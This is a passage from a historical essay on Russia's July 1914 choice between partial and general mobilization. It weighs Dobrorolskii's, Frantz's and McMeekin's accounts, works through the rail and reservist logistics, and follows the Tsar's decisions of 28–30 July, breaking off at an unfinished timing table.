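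Russia also came through the crisis well enough without a partial mobilization. The powers' ambassadors began meeting in London in December 1912 and agreed to create Albania, and Serbia did not get its port. Russia had only kept a class of conscripts in service, obtained some horses, guarded bridges and moved a few cavalry units. A few months later, the Period Preparatory to War made similar measures standard procedure. With these available, ministers had less reason to ask for a mobilization of a few districts, and the officers had never wanted one.

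Early in 1912 General Zhilinskii, the Chief of the General Staff, told the French military attaché, Matton, that the Austrians might soon advance into the Sandjak of Novi Pazar, the strip of Ottoman land between Serbia and Montenegro. If they did, he expected that Serbia and Montenegro would resist, Russia would have to intervene, and the alliances would then probably bring in everyone else. An officer who expected this sequence would have seen an Austria-only plan as preparation for the first few days of a larger war, and as likely to leave the army badly placed for the rest.

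The French alliance did not encourage such planning either. Its military convention did not cover an Austrian invasion of Serbia, although this was the most likely way for a war to start in the Balkans. Russia also had little military need to hurry in such a case. Every Austrian corps sent against Serbia was one fewer in Galicia, so a Russian commander might do better to wait. The diplomats needed a quick, visible measure, but they did not draft the mobilization schedules.

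The Tsar dismissed Kokovtsov at the beginning of 1914, on 30 January (12 February in the New Style) according to Wiśniewski (2014) in *Partia Konstytucyjno-Demokratyczna wobec wybuchu I wojny światowej*. The elderly Ivan Goremykin replaced him. The newspaper of the liberal Kadet party expected the change to make the government more reactionary at home. Kokovtsov's dismissal also removed the minister who had argued most firmly against partial mobilization. Zhilinskii left the General Staff soon afterwards to command the Warsaw district, and Yanushkevich took his place.

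According to Mental Floss, Count Berchtold, Austria-Hungary's foreign minister, had meanwhile drawn a different lesson from 1912, concluding that Serbia and Russia would always give way to military pressure. But *The First World War and the End of the Habsburg Monarchy* quotes the Austro-Hungarian Chief of the General Staff as saying that the army was so bitter about the abortive mobilization of 1912 that "a mobilisation can only now be ordered if war is certain". Russian ministers were therefore about to revive mobilization as a warning to an army that had stopped using it that way.

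### 24 July 1914

Sazonov received the text of the Austrian ultimatum on the morning of 24 July. After a tense conversation with the Austrian ambassador, Count Szápáry, he sent for Yanushkevich and discussed a partial mobilization with him. Yanushkevich agreed that the army could do it.

Sazonov had changed his mind since 1912, when he opposed the same kind of measure. Part of his old argument no longer applied. Then he had feared that Russian mobilization would make Serbia more stubborn about a port it did not need. Now Serbia faced demands that he thought no independent state could accept in full, and he wanted to make Austria-Hungary hesitate. But his other objection, that mobilizing would worsen relations with Austria-Hungary, still applied, and so did Kokovtsov's about Germany. Sazonov's answer to Kokovtsov's objection was to leave out the Warsaw and Vilna districts, which is reasonable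 if one thinks of mobilization as a message to a particular neighbour.

Yanushkevich then told Dobrorolskii, the head of the mobilization section, to bring him the papers for a partial mobilization. Frantz relates from Dobrorolskii's recollections that he warned Yanushkevich of serious military objections. The staff would have to improvise an entirely new concentration against Austria-Hungary and leave the Warsaw district's frontier with Galicia uncovered. The warning had no immediate effect, and Frantz supposes that political considerations outweighed it.

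The Council of Ministers met that afternoon and agreed to ask the other powers to seek more time for Serbia, and to request the Tsar's authority to mobilize the four districts if necessary. The proposal also covered the Black Sea and Baltic fleets. Austria-Hungary had no coast on the Baltic, so the Baltic Fleet's only likely enemy there was Germany. If the purpose was to avoid alarming Germany, including that fleet was careless, and it suggests that nobody had checked each item of the proposal against that purpose.

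### When the Tsar approved, and when Yanushkevich changed his mind

Accounts differ on what happened next. In the usual chronology, the ministers met without the Tsar on the afternoon of 24 July. Nicholas presided over a second meeting on 25 July at Krasnoe Selo, the army's summer camp outside the capital, and approved the partial mobilization in principle. Frantz describes a single crown council at Krasnoe Selo at five in the afternoon of 24 July, after which Yanushkevich returned to a meeting of the General Staff. The usual chronology is more likely to be right, since it allows for both the ministers' proposal and the Tsar's approval, and Frantz inferred dates from a memoir that did not always give them.

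The date of the General Staff meeting matters for judging Yanushkevich. Dobrorolskii wrote that by the time of this meeting his chief had "finally" grasped how dangerous a partial mobilization would be. If the meeting took place on the evening of 24 July, Yanushkevich knew of the danger before the Tsar gave his approval and either failed to say so or failed to convince him. If it followed the Krasnoe Selo council of 25 July, he may have believed in the measure until after Nicholas had approved it. The later date fits Dobrorolskii's account, which describes the council first and then the General Staff meeting. It would also make Yanushkevich look more honest, but would not suggest that he understood his job any better.

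Danilov, the officer best qualified to advise on a new concentration, missed the first discussions because he was travelling in the Caucasus. He returned to St. Petersburg around 26 July and objected as strongly as Dobrorolskii had. In his later account of the war, he described a partial mobilization as an improvisation that would bring hesitation and disorder into work that depended on exact advance calculation. He had a further reason to dislike the measure, since he had wanted the main blow to fall on East Prussia and it left the districts facing that province unmobilized. But Dobrorolskii had reached the same conclusion from the call-up tables, and Dobrorolskii claimed that by then the idea had no supporters left in the military department.

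The foreign minister, Sazonov, kept recommending partial mobilization at Peterhof, the Tsar's summer residence, and expected good results from it. Dobrorolskii called 25, 26 and 27 July days of torment for the optimists and counted Sazonov among them. Yanushkevich, who now opposed partial mobilization, could not get his view accepted at Peterhof. He had the awkward task of telling the Tsar that an option he had endorsed a few days before would endanger the army.

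### How Yanushkevich could agree

The simplest explanation is that Yanushkevich was inexperienced. He had come to the General Staff from running its academy, after a career spent largely in the War Ministry's offices, and had never been responsible for a mobilization schedule. The foreign minister was also asking him in person for something that sounded modest. Yanushkevich answered before he sent for Dobrorolskii, whereas an older chief might have asked for a day to consult his sections.

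But his answer was defensible if Sazonov asked only whether the army could mobilize four districts. In a later version of his recollections, which Тарасов uses to correct the impression left by the first, Dobrorolskii explained that the four districts could technically have mobilized without delay, but that disaster threatened if the government then had to order general mobilization. This is consistent with his earlier statement that the staff had made no provision for a partial mobilization, as long as mobilization is distinguished from concentration. Officials in Kiev or Kazan had lists of reservists and could call them up. To learn of the danger, Sazonov would have had to ask where the troops would go and what would happen if Germany mobilized too, and a foreign minister had no particular reason to think of either question.

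Partial mobilization also had a precedent in 1912, when the Tsar was about to order one and the telegrams were already written, but his civilian ministers stopped him. Anyone who remembered this could easily have thought that partial mobilization was an existing option the government had once decided not to use. Sukhomlinov was in the best position to correct the mistake because he had been war minister throughout. He had pressed for the 1912 mobilization, apparently without much thought for how Germany would respond, and he is not known to have raised any technical objection in the Council on 24 July. The chief of staff was new and had little encouragement to speak up when his minister stayed silent.

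### What the ministers approved

The ministers believed they had approved a limited measure that they could hold in reserve, and each part of it sounded feasible. If Austria-Hungary attacked Serbia, they thought, the government could announce the measure and mobilize four districts while the rest of the army remained at peace. They also thought Russia could still order general mobilization later if Germany joined in.

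The General Staff's only written mobilization plan was Schedule 19, whose call-up lists covered the four districts as parts of a mobilization of the whole army. The staff had no procedure for expanding a mobilization from four districts to all of them. The approval of 25 July therefore authorized the first step of an operation whose later steps nobody had worked out. This had no immediate consequences because the approval was only in principle. Officers continued with the Period Preparatory to War, which had a written regulation, while diplomats still treated the partial mobilization as available.

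McMeekin has explained this gap in two ways, both of which Тарасов reports. In his 2011 book, he argues that the plan was unrealistic from the start and misled the country's leaders, and that Yanushkevich's mistake, "if it was one", set off the chain of events that led to war. In his 2013 book, he argues that the leaders knowingly used partial mobilization as a diplomatic trick. These explanations are hard to reconcile, because ministers whom the General Staff had misled about the plan were not using it as a trick. Sazonov's conduct over the following days supports the 2011 explanation better. He kept urging partial mobilization on the Tsar after the officers had turned against it, and he did so in private, with no French or British audience to impress.

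Christopher Clark, whom Тарасов discusses alongside McMeekin, takes a more moderate view, arguing that the decision narrowed the range of outcomes and made an alternative to war hard to imagine, though not impossible. Dominic Lieven stresses that diplomats still had several days to settle the crisis. Both judgments seem fair for 25 July, before Russia had mobilized any district or Austria-Hungary had declared war on Serbia. But the approval left Sazonov negotiating on the assumption that he had a middle course between doing nothing and mobilizing against Germany, while the officers who would have to carry it out were trying to persuade the Tsar to abandon it.

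## What mobilizing only four districts would have done to the army

The partial mobilization that the Tsar approved in principle on 25 July would have called up thirteen army corps. These differed from the thirteen corps that French officers counted on the Austro-Hungarian front when Schedule 19 put its main weight there. Frantz, in *Die russische Mobilmachung*, points out that many units from the Moscow and Kazan districts were due to assemble in the Warsaw district, on either the Galician or the Prussian frontier. A call-up in the four districts would have brought to war strength some troops that the planners intended for East Prussia, while some troops already guarding the Austrian border in southern Poland would have stayed at peace strength.

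Stone's *The Russian Army in the Great War* (2015) describes the four as the districts facing Austria, and the diplomats probably thought of them that way too, but only Kiev touched the Austrian frontier. Much of the mismatch came from Sukhomlinov's transfer of troops to the interior in 1910, after which a corps's peacetime garrison was a poor guide to where it would fight. Sergeev puts the transfer at 128 infantry battalions, the equivalent of four corps at 32 battalions each. Snopko cites 91 as the number of battalions that left the Warsaw district for central Russia.

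### The open northern side of Galicia

Austrian Galicia bordered Russia's Kiev district to the east and its Warsaw district to the north, and under variant A the Russians meant to attack from both. If only the four districts mobilized, armies advancing west from the Kiev district would have had a long stretch of frontier on their right held only by peacetime garrisons. Those garrisons were well below war strength, and most of their divisions could not move immediately. An Austrian force marching north toward Lublin could have pushed past them and come in behind the Russian advance.

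Dobrorolskii meant this when he warned Yanushkevich that the staff would have to leave the northern side of Galicia uncovered. His fear was reasonable, since Russia came close to catastrophe there in late August 1914 even with the whole army called up. In a war with Austria-Hungary alone the danger might have been smaller, because part of the Austrian army would have been busy in Serbia and the Russians could have stayed on the defensive until they were ready. But that campaign would have differed from the one in Schedule 19, and nobody had planned it.

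No arrangement of the other four districts could satisfy both the diplomats and the army. The obvious way to fill the gap was with corps from Moscow and Kazan, as Schedule 19 did, but that would have assembled mobilized troops in the district that the government had kept at peace to reassure Germany. Those corps would also have needed covering troops to protect them while they got off their trains, and supplies and transport from a district still on its peacetime routine.

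The two armies meant to face Germany were to be based on Vilna and Warsaw, according to Turner's *Russian mobilization 1914*. Both cities were in districts that the partial mobilization left out, so if Germany had attacked, these armies would have existed only as peacetime units waiting for their reservists.

### Where the trains could go

If the Moscow and Kazan corps could not assemble in the Warsaw district, the General Staff had to assemble them elsewhere. The district reached farther east than its name suggests. Snopko lists Brest among its counties, along with Kovel and Vladimir in Volhynia province. Kovel was one of the two railheads that served the Austrian frontier, so one of the lines that looked most useful for a war in Galicia ended in a district that would not be mobilized.

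Eight main railway lines ran from the interior to the western frontier. At most two of them, the ones to Proskurov, led to a district that the call-up covered.

By a rough calculation, avoiding the Warsaw district might have added five to ten days to the movement of the interior corps. Suppose, for illustration, that six of the thirteen corps had to come from Moscow and Kazan. At 130 trains each, they would need 780 trains. Two double-track lines to Proskurov, each carrying 32 military trains a day, would take about twelve days to dispatch them (780 ÷ 64). If one of the two was the single-track line, which could carry 14 trains a day, dispatch would take 17 days (780 ÷ 46). With the lines to Kovel and Brest as well, the railways could have carried 110 trains a day and finished in about a week. The real figures would depend on how many troops came from closer by and on whether Proskurov could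 unload 64 trains a day, which is doubtful.

An experienced railway staff could probably have managed all this, given time. A planner could also have questioned whether Germany would object to Russian trains arriving at Kovel, far from East Prussia. The boundary of the Warsaw district was an administrative line, and the Tsar's proposal of November 1912 had included only part of the district. In July 1914 the ministers treated the district as a single block, and the officers had a few days at most to suggest anything better. The officers argued against partial mobilization altogether and, as far as the surviving accounts show, did not offer a modified version.

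### Reservists who belonged elsewhere

Another difficulty was that a call-up in Moscow and Kazan would have reached reservists whose regiments remained at peace. According to Frantz, these districts were the Russian heartland, and their many reservists included men whom the army had assigned to units in other districts. The Warsaw district was an obvious destination, because officers did not want its regiments to fill up with Poles.

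A routine exercise in 1913 shows how much work it took to distribute reservists among units, even in a small call-up. According to Snopko, the staff of the Warsaw district had to specify how many reservists each unit would receive and from which counties. The 8,201 men summoned from Warsaw province reported to six assembly points and went on to twelve different garrisons, from Łomża in the north to Lublin in the south. The district's chief of staff issued his instructions on 28 May for training that began on 23 August, so the officials had almost three months. They would have worked faster in a crisis, but they would also have had to move far more men, some of them across half of European Russia.

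In a hypothetical case, 1,000 reservists are assigned to an assembly point in the Moscow district, 600 of them for local regiments and 400 for a regiment near Warsaw. Calling up only the 600 would be cleanest, but officials would have to summon men by destination, not simply by village or age group. This may have been possible in some places, since officials in Kiev county had worked out a separate, smaller call-up. If the usual notices went up and all 1,000 men came, the commander could hold the 400 at the assembly point, but they would have no regiment to feed or train them. The wait would probably have been disorderly, since Snopko mentions disturbances at peacetime gatherings of reservists, particularly when large groups could get alcohol.

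The commander might also be tempted to use the spare men to fill gaps in a local regiment, since the army expected to be short of reservists. If Germany then entered the war, the regiment near Warsaw would be 400 men short when it most needed them. The army would have to pull the men out of their new companies and send them to Warsaw by train, or find another 400. Sending them to Warsaw at the outset would avoid this, but then the Warsaw district would be mobilizing after all.

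Careful sorting could have avoided much of the harm of a partial mobilization, at least in theory, so Frantz's view that it would necessarily have destroyed the readiness of the whole army seems too strong. But in July 1914 the General Staff had not told its local officials how to do the sorting, and they would have had to start within hours of receiving the order.

### One corps, first partial and then general

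The officers' main fear was that Russia would mobilize four districts and then have to mobilize the rest. This example follows one corps through that sequence. The corps and its destinations are invented, but the figures for trains and readiness come from the French attachés. The corps is based in the Moscow district, and Schedule 19 sends it to Lublin. For the partial mobilization, the staff sends it to Proskurov instead, to keep it out of the Warsaw district.

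| When the general order arrives | What the corps has done | What the staff must undo |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Evening of day 1 | Reservists have heard the news and are settling their affairs | Almost nothing; the corps goes back to its Lublin timetable |
| Day 5 | Most reservists are in barracks; the railways are changing over to military traffic | The improvised timetable to Proskurov; any transfer of reservists who belong to other districts |
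| Morning of day 12 | 64 of its 130 trains have left for Proskurov | The movement itself |

By day 12 the staff would have no good option. The interior infantry became ready on about day 10, so at 32 trains a day roughly half the corps would be in transit. None of it would have arrived, because the journey took three to five days. If the staff let the movement finish, the last train would leave early on day 14 and the whole corps would end up on the wrong side of Galicia. Moving it to Lublin afterwards would take another 130 trains. That would require four days on a double line or more than nine on a single one, plus reloading time.

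If the staff instead sent the remaining 66 trains to Lublin, it would split the corps between two places, perhaps with the infantry in one and much of the artillery in the other. It could also leave the corps at Proskurov and send another to Lublin in its place, but then it would have to rewrite that corps's timetable too. By then several corps would have the same problem and be using the same lines. Meanwhile the Warsaw and Vilna districts would be on the first day of their own mobilization and would need some of those lines and wagons.

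The delay and disorder caused by switching plans after execution has begun increase steeply once the trains start to leave. Before then, the troops are mostly still in their own districts, and the damage is mainly to paperwork and the distribution of reservists. If the government had called up the four districts but kept every corps in its barracks, it could have switched to general mobilization with fairly little disruption. The distant Moscow and Kazan corps would even have had a head start. None of the surviving accounts mentions anyone proposing this in July 1914.

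Austria-Hungary's staff had prepared for a similar problem. According to *The First World War*, its chief, Conrad, had said he needed to know by the fifth day of mobilization whether he would be fighting only in the Balkans or also against Russia. Until then he could stop or reroute the transports without losing much time. The Russian staff had a comparable deadline for choosing between variants A and G, but no procedure for going from war with Austria-Hungary alone to war with Germany as well.

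The actual switch in 1914 was much less disruptive than the one in the example. By Frantz's account, the telegram for partial mobilization went out at about midnight on 29 July, and the general order followed a few minutes after six the next evening. Russia was under partial mobilization for about 18 hours. On the Kiev county timetable, the first reservists were not due in the city until the morning of the second day, so in most places the general order must have arrived before many men had left home. Because the army never had to switch on day 5 or day 12, the ease of the real switch is not good evidence that the officers were exaggerating.

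One mishap suggests how hard it would have been to keep the other districts from mobilizing. On 29 July, while a general mobilization still seemed certain, Yanushkevich telegraphed Warsaw that its first day would be 30 July. Frantz assumes that the other districts received the same warning. General Scheidemann mobilized his II Corps at Grodno, outside the four districts, on 30 July, before the general order had gone out. Frantz could not prove that anyone in St. Petersburg wanted this and thinks Scheidemann probably acted too hastily on his own initiative. A German observer across the border would have seen a corps near East Prussia mobilizing on the day Russia was supposedly mobilizing only against Austria-Hungary.

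### Impossible, or only dangerous?

Stone writes that Russia's mobilization experts were "aghast" at the idea of partial mobilization, which would have hopelessly disrupted their preparations and left the country helpless if Germany attacked. McMeekin, as Тарасов quotes him, goes further and calls it technically impossible, citing Dobrorolskii. McMeekin adds that Russia never fully carried it out, which is true but proves little about whether it was possible, because the Tsar replaced the order within a day.

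In Frantz's summary of his 1921 recollections, Dobrorolskii held that improvising a partial mobilization would have had disastrous consequences for the whole army if a general mobilization proved necessary a few days later. He kept this condition in *The Mobilization of the Russian Army in 1914*, which he published in Moscow in 1929 with a new version of his memoirs. According to Тарасов, he added an open admission there that the partial call-up itself was feasible.

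Stone's "helpless" also needs some qualification. He reports that the German plan of 1913–14 sent seventy divisions against France and only nine against Russia, and that in April 1913 the German staff had given up its alternative plan for an eastern offensive. According to Turner, the French and Russian staffs knew the outlines of the German plan. Nine German divisions could have hurt a disordered Russian army, particularly with the Austrians attacking from the south, but they could hardly have overrun Russian Poland by themselves. The harm to France was more certain, because France was counting on a Russian attack after the fifteenth day. A Russia still sorting out its trains would have attacked late or with fewer troops, while most of the German army was marching on Paris. Russian officers could not be sure that Germany would stick to its plan, however, and basing the defence of Poland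 on that assumption would have been reckless.

McMeekin's argument about motive depends partly on the claim that partial mobilization was impossible. He reasons that if the ministers ordered something they knew the army could not do, their purpose was not military, and he concludes that the order was a diplomatic trick. This inference is much weaker because the call-up itself was feasible. Nicholas also cancelled a general mobilization on 29 July to order the partial one, against his generals' wishes, which was a large sacrifice to make merely for show.

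### "War was already predetermined"

McMeekin also relies on Dobrorolskii's remark about the decisions of 24 and 25 July. Тарасов traces the remark's translations and complains that historians writing in English usually take it from the French or German version, so it has been translated twice.

| Version | Wording |
| --- | --- |
| Russian original, 1921 | *voina byla uzhe predreshena*: war was already predetermined |
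| German translation, 1922 | *der Krieg war bereits beschlossene Sache* |
| French translation, 1923 | *la guerre était déjà chose décidée* |
| McMeekin, 2011 | "already a settled matter" |
| Clark | "already a decided thing" |

A fair English equivalent of the impersonal Russian phrase would be "a foregone conclusion". The German phrase suggests that a group met and passed a resolution. Since Dobrorolskii was discussing Russian government meetings, a reader of the German naturally assumes that the Russian ministers decided on war. Тарасов argues that in context the remark could even mean that Germany had settled the question and Russia was slow to respond.

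The correction is useful, but it does not resolve every difficulty in the passage. The French and English versions do not name a culprit either. *New Light on 1914* (Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2017), a scholarly forum on the war's origins, also prints the rest of the sentence, in which Dobrorolskii dismisses the telegrams between Russia and Germany as "nothing but the staging for an historical drama". A better translation of the first half would not change that dismissal. Marc Trachtenberg, who wrote the forum's main essay, calls the view perhaps too extreme, although he too thinks the decisions of 24 and 25 July were very important.

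Trachtenberg notes that, in the same French text, Dobrorolskii said Russia could have avoided war in 1914 if men like Obruchev and Dmitrii Miliutin, the reforming war minister of the 1860s and 1870s, had been in charge of the army. So he did not think war was strictly inevitable. He may have meant that it had become inevitable under the men actually in office, or he may have been inconsistent, as people looking back on a disaster often are. Either way, the famous sentence is an old soldier's judgement on the crisis, not a report of what the ministers had decided.

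McMeekin's dates do not fit very well with his use of Dobrorolskii's remark. In 2011 he took it to mean that war was settled by 25 July and that later diplomacy did not matter. In 2013 he dated Russia's decision for a European war to 29 July, when Nicholas signed the order for general mobilization on the advice of all his ministers and generals. If 29 July is right, the question was still open four days after Dobrorolskii supposedly declared it closed.

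### What the witnesses had to gain

Dobrorolskii had reasons to exaggerate the dangers of partial mobilization. He wrote in 1921 while living in Belgrade, after the Whites' defeat in the Russian civil war, and he was defending his former chiefs. Frantz notes that Dobrorolskii expressly rejected the story that Sukhomlinov and Yanushkevich had deceived the Tsar. The best defence would have been that partial mobilization was impossible, so loyal officers had no choice. Dobrorolskii claimed only that it would be disastrous if general mobilization followed, which is some reason to believe him.

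His circumstances had changed by 1929. He had joined other former staff officers in opposing any further struggle against the Bolsheviks and had worked with a pro-Soviet journal in Berlin. Other émigrés suspected and avoided him, and in 1925 he moved to the Soviet Union, where he killed himself in 1933. A Moscow publisher had no need to protect the reputations of the Tsar's generals, yet his technical argument stayed much the same. The 1929 version doesn't independently confirm the earlier one, since he wrote both, and it still flattered him slightly by implying that his section's call-up lists were in order.

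Frantz was not there, but he is in some ways the better witness, because he accepted the military objections to a partial mobilization when it would have suited him to reject them. He wanted to show that Russia had unleashed the war by mobilizing against Germany, and a workable partial mobilization would have helped his case. He even added two objections that are missing from Dobrorolskii's warning as Frantz summarizes it, one about the assembly areas in the Warsaw district and the other about the reservists meant for other districts. He also had some knowledge of the Russian files, for he later published an analysis of documents that the German army had captured.

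### The claim that holds up

The evidence that Russia had no plan for partial mobilization is strong, and nobody has produced a timetable for concentrating the army against Austria-Hungary alone. But the claim applies more to concentrating the army than to the call-up, for which the districts had lists.

The army could probably have carried out a partial mobilization, despite the claim that it could not. The districts could summon their men, and on the night of 29 July they received an order to do so. They could also have moved the men toward Galicia, but slowly and with an exposed northern flank, which would have been a poor way to begin a war.

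The evidence does support the claim that Russia could not have mobilized only four districts safely if Germany then entered the war. Even then, the danger depended on timing. It was slight in the first day or two, greater once reservists had gone to the wrong regiments, and severe after the first corps had begun to leave by rail. McMeekin and, to some extent, Stone leave out the condition that Germany enter the war, which makes the generals' warning seem true in all circumstances.

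Frantz saw that the condition was political. Dobrorolskii was convinced that Germany and Austria-Hungary wanted war and would not wait until Russia had finished rearming, so he thought the general mobilization that would disrupt everything was almost certain to follow. Frantz thought this belief was unfounded. He also argued that the General Staff must have known that Germany would answer a general mobilization by opening hostilities at once. On this view, the officers were recommending a step that made war with Germany nearly certain in order to avoid being badly placed for a war that was still only possible. Their advice makes sense if the chance of German intervention was already very high. If it was only moderate, a few days of disorder in the timetables may have been a risk worth taking. Railway officers had no special competence to judge how likely intervention was.

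## How the choice was put to the Tsar, 28 to 30 July

Nicholas II heard the case against partial mobilization repeatedly between 28 and 30 July, and he twice refused to act on it. On the evening of 29 July he stopped a general mobilization that his generals wanted. When they asked for it again by telephone the next morning, he cut the call short. His foreign minister finally persuaded him to agree to it that afternoon.

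The best record from the time is the Foreign Ministry's diary, which Baron Mavrikii Shilling, the head of Sazonov's chancellery, kept. It came out in English as *How the war began in 1914* (Bridge and Shilling, 1925), and *Июльский кризис 1914 г* (Павленко, 2022) quotes long passages of the Russian text. Shilling did not attend the decisive audience with the Tsar, so the diary gives Sazonov's version of it, written down soon afterwards.

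*An Ambassador's Memoirs*, by the French ambassador Maurice Paléologue, is livelier and less reliable. In his entry for 29 July he writes that Austria-Hungary had ordered general mobilization the evening before, but it did so on 31 July, after Russia. The mistake makes Russia's general mobilization look like a reply to Austria's, which suited France as Russia's ally.

### Two orders for the Tsar to sign

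Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia on 28 July. Three days earlier, the Tsar had approved a partial mobilization for this kind of emergency, reportedly leaving Sazonov to choose the date. But Sazonov now wanted more than a partial mobilization. According to Dobrorolskii, whose recollections Frantz summarizes, Sazonov told Yanushkevich that day that a general war was unavoidable and that the army should mobilize without further delay. By the evening two orders were ready for the Tsar, one for general and one for partial mobilization.

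In Paléologue's account, Sazonov was more cautious that same day, and complained that the General Staff was restless and that he was having "great difficulty in holding them in". Sazonov may have changed his mind between the two conversations, or he may have told an ally what the ally wanted to hear, since Paléologue had just asked him for restraint. Both witnesses had a stake in their accounts, since Dobrorolskii wanted to show that the leading civilian had come round to the soldiers' view, and Paléologue wanted to show that he himself had urged caution.

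The two orders looked like equal alternatives on paper. Yanushkevich had been trying for days to persuade the Tsar that they were not, and giving the Tsar two similar documents to sign probably made that harder.

### 29 July: signatures and a German warning

On the morning of 29 July Yanushkevich handed Dobrorolskii the general order, signed by the Tsar, with 30 July as the first day of mobilization. According to Mental Floss' *The Opening Shots of The Great War*, a popular history, Nicholas signed both the general and the partial order that morning, so that Sazonov could publish either one if Austria-Hungary did not halt its operations against Serbia. This is plausible because it would explain how the partial order could go out so quickly that night. It would also weaken McMeekin's claim that Russia decided on a European war when the Tsar signed the general order, because he would not yet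 have chosen between two incompatible orders.

The general order also needed the signatures of three ministers, and Dobrorolskii spent most of the day collecting them. Frantz lists the ministers of war, the navy and foreign affairs, but the third was more likely the interior minister, Nikolai Maklakov, whose officials would have to call up the reservists. Tarasov mentions that Dobrorolskii visited Maklakov, who was praying fervently in his study. Admiral Grigorovich, the navy minister, was astonished by the order and told Dobrorolskii that the fleet was in no condition to fight Germany. He evidently signed anyway, and no account has him repeating the objection to the Tsar.

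Meanwhile Count Pourtalès, the German ambassador, called on Sazonov at least twice. On his first visit he brought what he called pleasant news, that Germany would keep urging Vienna to make concessions, provided that Russia kept this secret and did not mobilize prematurely. Sazonov discussed this with his closest officials and concluded that Germany probably wanted to lull Russia and gain time for its own preparations.

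On the later visit Pourtalès delivered a warning from the German chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, that if Russia continued its military preparations, even without mobilizing, Germany would feel obliged to mobilize and would then attack immediately. Sazonov answered that he now had no doubt why Austria-Hungary was so unyielding. Pourtalès jumped up and protested at the insult, and Sazonov replied drily that Germany still had a chance to prove him wrong.

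As Shilling recorded it, the warning covered measures Russia had been taking since 26 July. If these were already enough to bring on a German attack, Sazonov had little reason to think that leaving the Warsaw and Vilna districts out of the mobilization would prevent one. The wording may have been milder than he remembered. A telegram the Bavarian envoy sent at seven that evening (Dirr, 1925, *Bayerische Dokumente zum Kriegsausbruch und zum Versailler Schuldspruch*) describes a friendly exchange between Sazonov and Pourtalès about the chancellor's declaration. The envoy may have heard only about the first visit, or the German embassy may have been playing down a quarrel.

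Just after Pourtalès left, the Tsar telephoned Sazonov. Wilhelm II, the German emperor, had sent Nicholas a telegram begging him not to let matters come to war and promising to use his influence in Vienna. The two emperors were related and had begun writing to each other directly the night before. In their first messages, which crossed, Nicholas asked Wilhelm to restrain Austria-Hungary and Wilhelm asked Nicholas not to take up Serbia's cause. Sazonov told the Tsar about the chancellor's warning and said he doubted that Wilhelm was sincere. Nicholas telegraphed Berlin to ask why the ambassador's tone differed so much from the emperor's, and proposed international arbitration. He also authorized Sazonov to confer immediately with Sukhomlinov and Yanushkevich.

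### The Tsar cancels the general order

Paléologue reports that Nicholas Basily, the deputy director of Sazonov's chancellery, visited him and told him the outcome of the military discussions. The senior officers had reached the same conclusion about a partial mobilization as Dobrorolskii. Basily said the German warning had decided the matter. That may have been true for Sazonov, but Dobrorolskii had been collecting signatures for the general order since the morning.

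By 9.30 p.m. Dobrorolskii was at the central telegraph office and the operators were ready to send the general order. Yanushkevich then telephoned and told him to hold it. Nicholas had received another telegram from Wilhelm, who wrote that he was working for a direct understanding between Austria-Hungary and Russia. Nicholas decided on his own authority to order a partial mobilization instead, despite his generals' renewed objections. The new order went out at about midnight.

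Dobrorolskii went back to Yanushkevich's office, openly annoyed. Yanushkevich told him the Tsar had said that he took full responsibility for the partial mobilization and that the military had done everything in its power to bring about a general one. If Dobrorolskii reported this fairly, it is good evidence that the Tsar had understood the advice, because he would have had no need to absolve his generals if he had thought the two plans equally sound.

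The Foreign Ministry's statements to other governments that evening are harder to defend. At seven, while Dobrorolskii was preparing to send the general order, the Bavarian envoy reported that Russia would order mobilization against Austria-Hungary that night. By Paléologue's account, Basily told him at eleven that the government would mobilize the thirteen corps and begin general mobilization in secret. Neither report proves much alone, but together they are the best support for McMeekin's view that partial mobilization was a diplomatic front. Some officials do seem to have intended it as one for a few hours on 29 July, but the Tsar's decision to stop the general order shows that he did not.

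Paléologue's times do not fit Dobrorolskii's very well. If Nicholas had cancelled the general order by 9.30, then Basily was still describing it as government policy an hour and a half later. The news may have been slow to reach the Foreign Ministry, which sent for Paléologue's first secretary at 11.45 to correct what Basily had said. Paléologue then told Paris only about the mobilization of the thirteen corps. His times call for some caution, because the late correction gives him a good excuse for leaving the general mobilization out of his report.

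### 30 July: from refusal to consent

The morning papers reported that Austria-Hungary had bombarded Belgrade. Sazonov, Sukhomlinov, Yanushkevich and Aleksandr Krivoshein, the influential agriculture minister, agreed that Russia had to mobilize fully, and then telephoned the Tsar. Yanushkevich asked for permission to replace the orders already sent. Nicholas refused firmly and said he was ending the conversation. Yanushkevich just had time to tell him that Sazonov, the foreign minister, was in the room and wanted to speak to him. After a silence the Tsar agreed to listen, and Sazonov asked for an audience. Nicholas told him to come at three with General Tatishchev, whom the Tsar was about to send to Berlin.

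*Tsar and the War* (Taranaki Daily News, 1927) summarizes the account Sazonov later gave in a French review. In it, Sazonov places the call and at first does not recognize the voice of the Tsar, who was unused to the telephone. The summary does not mention the refusal that Yanushkevich had just received.

Yanushkevich wanted Sazonov to use a political argument at the audience. As Dobrorolskii remembered it, the argument was that a partial mobilization would let Wilhelm extract a promise of neutrality from France, and Germany would then declare war on a Russia stuck halfway through its mobilization. This was a poor argument, because French leaders visiting St. Petersburg the week before had said they would honour the alliance. When Paléologue brought another such assurance on the evening of 30 July, Sazonov answered, "I was sure of France." No account of the audience has Sazonov using the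 argument.

Before leaving for Peterhof, Sazonov saw Paléologue and had lunch at Donon's restaurant with Krivoshein and Shilling. They agreed that he must insist on general mobilization, because war with Germany was coming and anything less would lead to certain catastrophe.

By Sazonov's account, the Tsar looked tired and anxious. Wilhelm had sent a telegram warning that a Russian mobilization against Austria-Hungary would endanger or destroy his role as mediator, and that the decision between peace and war now rested with Nicholas. Nicholas complained that Wilhelm was asking for the impossible and had forgotten that Austria-Hungary had mobilized first. He said he had consented only to a partial mobilization, and that it would be "madness" to stop that too, because Russia would be left disarmed against Austria-Hungary.

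Wilhelm's telegram probably did more to change the Tsar's mind than the generals' arguments about trains. The Tsar had overruled the generals the night before to avoid provoking Germany, and Wilhelm was now objecting even to partial mobilization. Dobrorolskii, who disagreed with Sazonov about much else, also recalled that the Tsar had acted on the latest news from Berlin.

Sazonov argued for about an hour. He said Germany had decided on a collision, because it had rejected every conciliatory proposal and had not restrained its ally, which it could easily have done. He thought it better to prepare carefully for war, even at the risk of provoking it, than to be caught unready for fear of giving a pretext. In Paléologue's account, he added that stopping at that point would dislocate the army and dismay Russia's allies. According to the diary, Nicholas resisted for a long time because he understood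 that the measure, though militarily necessary, might hasten the war. In the end he agreed that failing to prepare for an apparently inevitable war would be more dangerous. Sazonov then went to telephone Yanushkevich.

The accounts disagree about when he made this call.

| Account | Time of the audience | Time of consent |
| --- | --- | --- |
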